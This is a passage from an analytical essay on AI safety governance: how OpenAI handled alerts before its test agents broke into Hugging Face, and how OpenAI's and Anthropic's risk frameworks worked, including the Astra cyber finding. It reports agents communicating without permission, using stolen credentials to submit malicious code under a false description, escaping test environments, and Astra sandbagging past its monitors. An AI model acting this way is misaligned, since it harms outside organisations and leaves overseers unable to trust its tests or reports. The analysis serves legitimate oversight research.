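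There was little independent oversight to erode. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that no federal rule requires companies to report on their internal models, and that the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. Something like the closeness that Barkett and colleagues describe did appear in the investigation afterwards. METR wrote that it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

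The public record indicates that OpenAI's information was scattered across teams. It contains weaker evidence that people had grown used to a known deviation, and the decision of 27 June is the main exception. Covino and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had rules on when to escalate such incidents, and whether staff had followed them. OpenAI has since said it had a response plan and is strengthening it. Knowing whether the on-call staff followed the plan in June would help show whether they broke a norm or never had a clear one.

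### Why dismissing alerts feels right

Someone who dismisses an alert is usually right. If 2 in every 1,000 alerts point to a real danger, a responder who dismisses them all without looking is right 99.8 per cent of the time but misses every real danger.

Experience does little to correct the habit. After 300 dismissals, a responder still has about a 55 per cent chance of never having been wrong. Responders who have been wrong may not know it, because the harm can appear weeks later in someone else's system.

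If checking an alert takes an hour, a company spends 500 hours for each danger it finds. That is reasonable compared with the consequences of missing a danger, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training.

The figure of 2 in 1,000 applies only when nobody knows anything else about an alert, and the responders on 27 June knew more. Suppose that agents communicate without permission in half of all real dangers but in only 1 in 100 false alarms. Finding such communication would then raise the chance of a real danger from 0.2 per cent to about 9 per cent.

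Suppose that unauthorised internet access is equally telling, and that the two signs are independent within each group of alerts. Somebody who knows about both should put the chance of danger at about 83 per cent. If missing a real danger is five times as bad as stopping the test, the company should stop whenever the chance is above 20 per cent. Two teams that each know about only one sign will put the chance at 9 per cent and let the test run. Both decisions are reasonable given what each team knows, but the company as a whole has enough information to stop.

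In practice the signs would probably be correlated, so the second sign would add less than this. The example still shows how structural secrecy can lead to a bad decision even when no one is careless or complacent.

The number of agents makes this harder. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggested that one employee may have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, relying on summaries written by other models. Those models may explain a sign away before any person sees it. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the agents' records for its own investigation, it found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and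 the model reviewing the record did not make clear that this was deceptive.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The alerts come from automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and page staff at any hour about the most severe findings, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary.

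The rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 severe alerts are real, and that responders can clear 900 of the false ones in half an hour. That leaves 100 unresolved alerts, including both real ones. Continuing by default lets both dangers go on, while pausing by default stops 100 activities, 98 of them needlessly. Pausing is worthwhile if missing a danger does more than 50 times as much harm as a pause.

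The rule also removes the option that the on-call staff took in June, when they confirmed that the agents were doing something unintended but concluded that it did not require a halt. Under the new rule, a true alert that the company has classed as severe leads to a pause even if the behavior seems tolerable. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove the danger.

Half an hour is a sensible limit for systems this fast. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, so a rule that allowed a day for discussion would have been too slow.

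Production pressure can still affect how a company classifies alerts. Staff who have paused dozens of tests over false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next alert too quickly, and their managers will be tempted to narrow the definition of "severe". A company could guard against this by recording why staff cleared each alert and having another team re-examine some of those decisions.

Restarting evaluations after a pause also needs a standard. OpenAI had paused some evaluations in early July, and the attack came after it resumed them. It now promises clearer rules on who can approve a restart. Those rules will help only if approvers must have evidence that the underlying cause is gone, not just one known fault.

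### Hindsight and the study of failures

All of this is easier to see in hindsight. An alert about odd network activity looks like an obvious warning once people know that an attack followed, but at the time it was about agents behaving like hackers in a hacking test. Even one of the METR investigators was surprised by the incident, as they wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

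OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. Before anyone knew the outcome, the company had decided that the agents should work separately, and by 27 June its responders knew that the agents were communicating. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring also did so without knowing the outcome.

OpenAI seems unsure how strongly to fault itself for not responding sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

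Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so they were bound to do well on it. A fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour the monitors' designers had not seen.

Critics can also object that researchers in this field mostly study disasters. Suppose nine in ten large technical projects run under production pressure, and the pressure has no effect on safety. A researcher who picked three disasters would still have a 73 per cent chance of finding pressure in all of them. To learn whether pressure makes disasters more likely, the researcher would also have to study projects that went well.

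Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often those mechanisms end in failure. Companies rarely open their files to outsiders when nothing has gone wrong. The research on airlines' near misses is a partial answer because it covers events that ended safely.

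AI companies now have a similar record to study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026, based partly on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. Covino and colleagues call the Hugging Face attack the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely by themselves. Most of the earlier incidents therefore seem to have led to nothing comparable, and the staff who let work continue after them may often have been right. Comparing how the companies handled all 44 would show more about the consequences of dismissing signs than another study of the one attack that followed.

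Barkett and colleagues propose a different test, which uses only public documents. They would compare the changes between successive versions of each company's safety framework with events at the time. If a company is learning, it should strengthen or qualify its capability thresholds when it has new safety findings. If it is normalising risk, its rules should become more permissive, and the changes should follow what its competitors do.

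## Conditional commitments that turn a future risk into a present task

The comparison that Barkett and colleagues propose is possible because AI companies write down in advance what would make them stop. Writing it down also helps more immediately, because people who have already decided what a warning sign means do not have to judge it for the first time when it appears and a launch is pending.

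An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will have specified safeguards in place or delay its work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the idea in September 2023, the same month Anthropic adopted its own policy of that name. The table shows the parts of such a commitment, using the highest threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as an example.

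| Part | OpenAI's version for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Somebody uses a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own |
| Capability threshold | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
| Test | Automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance, then expert studies if needed |
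| Required safeguard | Protection against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour, during development as well as after release |
| Rule for delay | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet this standard |
| Who decides | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees them |

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to get close to that setup. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people often find ways to get more out of a model later. The advisory group considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores, and can ask for longer studies such as laboratory trials.

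OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing kind of harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

### Why a promise about the future should produce work today

Suppose a company expects to have a model in 12 months that is above a threshold requiring safeguards. The safeguards will take 18 months at the usual pace, or 10 if several departments make them a priority. At the usual pace, the finished model will have to wait six months. Managers who want to launch it therefore have a reason to help the safety team now, even if they think the harm will never happen. Prevention usually brings little reward because nobody can see its results, but in this case it lets the company launch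 the model sooner.

Anthropic hoped for this effect when it wrote its policy, wanting staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models so that a large and growing organisation would understand their importance. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, did not think the promise had to be unbreakable, because he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly called safe.

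METR also expected if-then commitments to appeal to people who disagree about the danger. An executive who sees a 2 per cent chance of a model reaching the threshold expects the promise to cost only 2 per cent of what a pause would cost, and may accept that to calm the critics. A colleague who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects to need the protection. Both can support the same policy if they agree on what test result would show that AI had become dangerous, even if they disagree about how dangerous it will become.

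METR said this argument holds only if the tests are accurate enough. The doubtful executive may also want to renegotiate the agreement if a model does reach the threshold, having supported the promise because it seemed unlikely to require anything of the company.

METR foresaw one form of this problem, in which only the careful companies stop. It suggested letting a company continue if it believed its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable danger, had exhausted other ways to prevent that danger, and told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's framework has a milder version of this exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

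In its 2023 description, METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause, and envisaged an indefinite pause for the most extreme abilities. Karnofsky, by contrast, says that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Many readers still read Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop alone if necessary, and he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

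### How an unobserved risk gets on the list

An if-then commitment can hold attention only on the risks it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely:

1. Plausible: staff can identify a causal path from the model's ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: they can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
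4. Net new: nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

None of OpenAI's criteria requires the harm to have happened already. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Three groups of abilities met the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

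OpenAI put five other risks into its research categories: carrying out a long attack without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. The company lists possible responses to these risks but sets no threshold at which it must stop work. Work on them is therefore not tied to a launch, so other departments lack that reason to hurry.

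The demand for measurability excludes risks that a company cannot test, whether they are abstract or concrete. AI that improves itself is among the more abstract dangers in the document, but OpenAI tracks it because staff can test how well a model does research. Nuclear weapons are concrete, but much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study how a model might help with them. The excluded risks include some of the most worrying ones, because a model that undermines its safeguards might behave well during the test.

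The requirement that harm be severe excludes other risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that needing society's help does not excuse the company from doing its own part. Google still lists large-scale manipulation, so two companies looking at much the same evidence can disagree about which risks to include.

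OpenAI addresses misalignment by tying the risk to an ability that staff can test. If a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. It does so because a model able to get past its monitoring and isolation could undermine its defences against every other risk.

This left a gap. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July 2026 escape, as High, but the framework required those safeguards for large-scale internal use, and the escape happened during testing. The escape also closely resembled the first research category, a long attack without human direction, for which OpenAI had no threshold.

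Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covered misalignment in a separate part that the company called exploratory. It proposed two levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on how well a model understands its own situation and how stealthily it could act. At the first level, the company could not rule out that the model would undermine human control, so it would automatically monitor the model's written reasoning. At the second, that monitoring would no longer be enough, and the company was still researching what to do. Google DeepMind made the risk easier to test by asking whether a model *could* deceive its overseers rather than whether it would, but this test cannot distinguish a trustworthy model from a dangerous one if both are capable of deception.

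All three companies have revised their frameworks. Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy in February 2026, and Google's current version also dates from 2026. OpenAI still appears to be using its second version, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, which kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Safety* news page lists no replacement between early October and 9 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from 17 November, covers the same three tracked categories.

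### ASL-3: a threshold that held attention

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, dealt mainly with the risk that people of modest skill and resources could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Researchers worked on classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

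Engineers had to run the filters smoothly and cheaply in live products. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that outside platforms offering Anthropic's models ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a public goal that the company's leaders supported. The officer responsible for the policy met regularly with many departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the protections.

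Karnofsky thinks that without such a goal, only some people would have made the work a priority, and protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The threshold seems to have prevented the failure described earlier, in which people notice a risk but never decide what to do about it.

The evidence comes from Karnofsky, who helped invent Anthropic's policy, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic credits its example, though companies with equally capable models might have built filters anyway. Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

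Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company expanded its security work and concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its network, which make it hard to copy files that large. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that they drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

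Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks protecting against such theft was unrealistic in the time available. He believes Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard, which excluded it, without the limits on outgoing data.

ASL-3 is good evidence that a threshold can make a company concentrate, but weaker evidence that the company will concentrate on the right safeguard. The people who write a threshold have to guess years ahead which safeguard will matter most. If they guess wrong, the commitment keeps staff working on the wrong one.

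### ASL-4: when urgency disappeared

In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details after learning more about the models that would need it. People generally understood that ASL-4 would involve protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders came to think there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within about two years.

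The safeguards were much further away. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the necessary protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

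He found that the goals were "daunting and abstract" and that the urgency of ASL-3 had gone. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

The earlier example shows why. Safeguards would take 18 months at the usual pace and 10 months with urgency, so working harder saved the company a six-month wait. Suppose they would instead take ten years at the usual pace and eight with urgency. Even if it worked harder, the company would have to wait seven years to use a finished model. If nobody believes it will wait that long, there is little point in hurrying. The company could avoid the wait only by changing the rule or concluding that the model has not reached the threshold.

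Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. This claim is about motivation and does not show that the harder safeguards were unnecessary. If a model needs protection from the most capable states, an easier target will motivate staff more but still leave the model exposed. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it kept the harder safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

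### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because people understood the policy to require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

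Even an honest assessor will want more evidence before declaring a model dangerous if that declaration has severe consequences. Let *q* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm from wrongly clearing it, and *C* the loss from wrongly declaring it dangerous. Declaring it dangerous is better when *qH* > (1−*q*)*C*, or equivalently when *q* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 9. If declaring the model dangerous only requires adding some filters, at a cost of 1, the company should declare it dangerous once *q* passes 10 per cent. If the declaration requires a long pause, at a cost of 81, the company should wait until *q* passes 90 per cent. A stricter consequence can therefore make a company slower to act on uncertain evidence.

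The calculation is less favourable to the public if the company counts only the harm it would suffer itself. If that is a tenth of the total, *H* falls to 0.9, and the company will not add even the cheap filters until *q* passes 53 per cent. Softening the consequence makes it easier to be honest about a model, but does not make the company count the harm to others.

Anthropic admitted that its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 was partly subjective. The more a verdict relies on judgement, the easier it is for people to reach the one they need, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether pressure had influenced a verdict like this.

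### Stuck between safe and dangerous

A company also has to estimate *q*, which Anthropic has found very difficult for biological weapons. Its models entered the grey zone when they began to pass quick tests of biological knowledge.

Suppose that a model able to help an amateur build a weapon passes such a test 99 per cent of the time, and a model that knows the facts but could not give enough practical help passes 90 per cent of the time. If staff initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, they should lower that estimate to 4 per cent if it fails, but raise it only to 32 per cent if it passes. The test is therefore good at clearing weak models, but staff learn almost nothing from it once every new model passes.

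A trial in a real laboratory is a better test because it can compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. Anthropic supported a long trial of this kind, but more than nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

When a trial is slow, a reassuring result goes out of date faster than an alarming one. If the trial finds that an older model gave amateurs a lot of help, its more capable successors probably would too, so the finding is still useful. But if the older model gave little help, its successors might still give a great deal.

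METR's original plan assumed that the moment of danger would be clearer. A company using the escape clause would tell the authorities about immediate catastrophic risks, and Anthropic hoped that reaching its thresholds would let it persuade governments and rivals to act. In practice, Anthropic found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case to present to others. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. He argues that a company that paused alone while the danger was still unclear would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

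At ASL-3, Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by adopting the safeguards without waiting for proof, and it found the burden reasonable. This rule is sensible when the safeguard is a filter but harder to follow when it is a pause, because a company that pauses without being able to show its model is dangerous may still be unable to show that it is safe a year later.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

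OpenAI acted under the same kind of uncertainty at a higher threshold. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model weights. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber concerns.

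Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Astra is at least a partial counterexample, but OpenAI released the model 27 days after the announcement, so whether it is a full one depends on what counts as significant. The two companies had also switched roles. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said a week after OpenAI's announcement that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

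The grey zone for Astra lasted 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test of its ability to turn software flaws into attacks. In expert-led trials, it took over a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

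A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is much easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons. A working attack on real software is direct evidence of the ability, and staff can safely produce such an attack in days. OpenAI was also able to put the safeguards in place within weeks, by tightening its security and strengthening Astra's training. The Astra case therefore met Karnofsky's conditions for a useful threshold, and it is little evidence of what would happen at a threshold whose safeguards would take years.

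The Hugging Face escape makes it harder to tell how much credit the framework deserves. It had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI would probably have tightened its security without any framework. *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, links the two-week pause in training to the escape, in which Astra played no part. But OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of the finding of 7 August. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August, waiting to move to more secure systems. So the threshold seems to have had its own effect, though the escape may have made people more willing to obey it.

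It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule, which was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. The framework did not yet contain any such safeguards. OpenAI announced new controls along with its finding and stopped only the work that failed to meet them. This could be seen as following the rule, since OpenAI specified the safeguards at once and acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the rule could also be read more strictly as requiring a complete halt, whereas OpenAI wrote a standard that allowed some work to continue.

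OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, and Astra was on sale about two weeks later under the old version. Anthropic had likewise put off defining its higher levels. Putting off the details is reasonable while a risk is remote, but staff may end up defining adequate protection when a finished model is on hold until they do. An advance commitment was supposed to avoid that production pressure.

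By the standard Barkett and colleagues proposed, OpenAI's changes so far look more like learning than like growing used to danger, because they came after new evidence and made the rules stricter. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research and internal use as well as public release, including the stage at which the July escape happened. The published text of the new framework will be better evidence, because it will show which of these protections OpenAI is willing to keep as obligations.

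The next threshold may be harder. In the post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's framework requires only stronger security at that level. At the Critical level, OpenAI must again halt development until it has specified safeguards. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

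Tests could also become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests (known as sandbagging) without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had little evidence of Astra doing so without such pressure. Still, sandbagging is one of the research categories, and a model that did it could cross a threshold while its test results stayed below it.

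### The objection from risk management

Siméon Campos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, raised a more basic objection in October 2023, soon after the first policies appeared. He called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong". In established industries, a company first decides what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable, then shows that its product stays below that level. The AI policies described severe harms and dangerous abilities but did not specify an acceptable probability of harm.

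The omission matters because two companies can adopt the same threshold and the same type of safeguard while accepting very different risks. Both can say they have filters, even if one company's filters let through one dangerous request in ten and the other's let through one in a thousand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, made a similar complaint about the framework's second version. It described the structure as more sensible than before, but said the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

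Other early readers worried that governments would treat voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. In October 2023, METR edited its description to say that the policies were not a substitute and that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting offer one defence against Campos. If nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, a company that published one would be inventing a number. Staff can at least observe the capability that a threshold describes. Karnofsky adds that rigid requirements can lead people to follow a rule's wording but neglect its purpose, and a numerical target would be easy to meet in that way.

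These are good reasons not to demand a precise figure for the whole risk, but weaker reasons for leaving out figures on the safeguards, which companies can test. OpenAI's framework requires staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard. Before releasing Astra, the company disclosed that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has other layers of protection, so not all of the remaining 8.5 per cent would have succeeded in practice. But OpenAI did not give the pass mark in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed easily, barely passed, or passed a mark that the company chose after seeing the score.

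## Public goals, risk reports and outside review in place of hard commitments

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to hold back models whose risks it could not keep acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version replaced that commitment with public goals, regular risk reports and some outside review.

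Anthropic's reason was that no developer controls the total risk from AI. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks a pause would not persuade some developers close behind the leaders to pause too, because they would see it as an opportunity.

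### What replaced the promise

The policy now has two lists of safeguards, one that applies to Anthropic whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. The lists differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with full access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls that bind the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to finish certain security projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish the results.

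Anthropic would still delay a model of that kind if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that all its rivals at that level had contained the risk and it had not yet matched them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that this reverses the default. The old policy required strict safeguards by default and let Anthropic lower them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

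The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals. Many of them require people in different departments to work together, and Anthropic (2026) hopes that stating the goals publicly will push those people to make time. Because the goals have deadlines, they require work even if nothing has gone wrong, unlike capability thresholds, which require action only when a model comes near them. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not promise to delay a model over a missed goal.

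Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. In each report, the company gives an overall level of risk, explains whether the benefits justify it, and describes any changes to safeguards and any goals missed since the last report. In Ocasio's terms, the report is a regular channel, because at least twice a year the experts who draft it, the executives who approve it and the board that receives it all have to spend time on risks that have not yet happened.

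Karnofsky had seen this work on a smaller scale with a 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards. Writing it showed staff where their protections were weakest. Afterwards, when somebody proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the change would have to be explained in the next update. However, each report may leave out the 30 days before its publication, so a change made just after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months.

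Outside review brings in people who are not used to the company's habits. A reviewer sees the risk report with few or no redactions and publishes comments on its evidence and reasoning. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The policy requires such a review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can also require a review, which may be private.

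### Karnofsky's case for softer promises

Karnofsky argues that a public goal is most useful if it is ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile as circumstances change. He compares setting such a goal to running a 5K, which he runs faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to set a world record. Staff drawing up the roadmap asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and tried to imagine situations in which they would regret the promise.

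Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 and ASL-4 supports the claim that people work harder towards a target they can reach. But ASL-3 combined an achievable target with the threat of a delayed launch, so this experience does not show that people will work as hard without a severe penalty for failure.

Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are enough of an incentive. He believes the old policy worked mainly because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. People who endangered the goal met resistance, but they never had to sacrifice everything else for it.

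But the prospect of embarrassment only motivates a company to meet a goal if it outweighs the value of using the engineers elsewhere. Suppose the company rates the embarrassment of missing a goal at 2 and the engineers' time needed to meet it at 1. The company will meet the goal. If a rival's launch raises the value of that time to 5, the company will let the goal slip, even though the risk has not changed. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could have delayed a launch worth far more than 5.

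He also argues that risk reports encourage honesty. A report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is, so its writers no longer face the pressure to find a model safe and have less reason to slant their findings.

But if a bad finding has no automatic consequence, the company may do nothing about it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Chris Painter of METR, who is concerned that the change could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. That would be normalisation of deviance, even if the risks were better documented. Karnofsky himself says he cannot be confident that the new approach will work.

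### Was it ever a commitment?

Many critics replied that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can revise it when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was hard and took a year from when he began pushing for the change in February 2025. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a promise is bad.

The old policy's exception for less careful rivals does not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz thinks the exception read like a provision for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold before its rivals do.

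These critics argue that a company should be held to account for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right. Few of them wanted Anthropic to keep the promise no matter what. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz was glad that the company had changed course openly and in advance.

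This complaint affects whether the new goals can work, because Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to enforce them. Missing a goal will embarrass Anthropic only if people still expect it to do what it says. By changing its most prominent promise, the company may have weakened the incentive the roadmap depends on.

Some people had relied on that promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Evan Hubinger publicly told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic had committed to pausing were very clear. He now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

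Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He also thought they had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He said that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and said he was among those at fault. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in the complaints but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what.

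Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, but think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals. They also say the company should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective action. They conclude that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

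For risks that have not yet happened, choosing achievable goals may matter more than breaking the promise. A list of achievable goals will tend to include testing a filter, which engineers know how to do, and leave out showing that a highly capable model has no dangerous aims, which nobody knows how to do. Karnofsky can reply that the old policy set standards for the hardest problems without getting anyone closer to meeting them, and that the recommendations to industry still cover those problems. The first eight months of the roadmap provide some evidence for both sides.

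### How the goals turned out

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal, so readers can compare the company's grades with what it promised. The table covers the February goals that Anthropic had completed or withdrawn by 19 October.

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
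| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants them to behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways round the biological-weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

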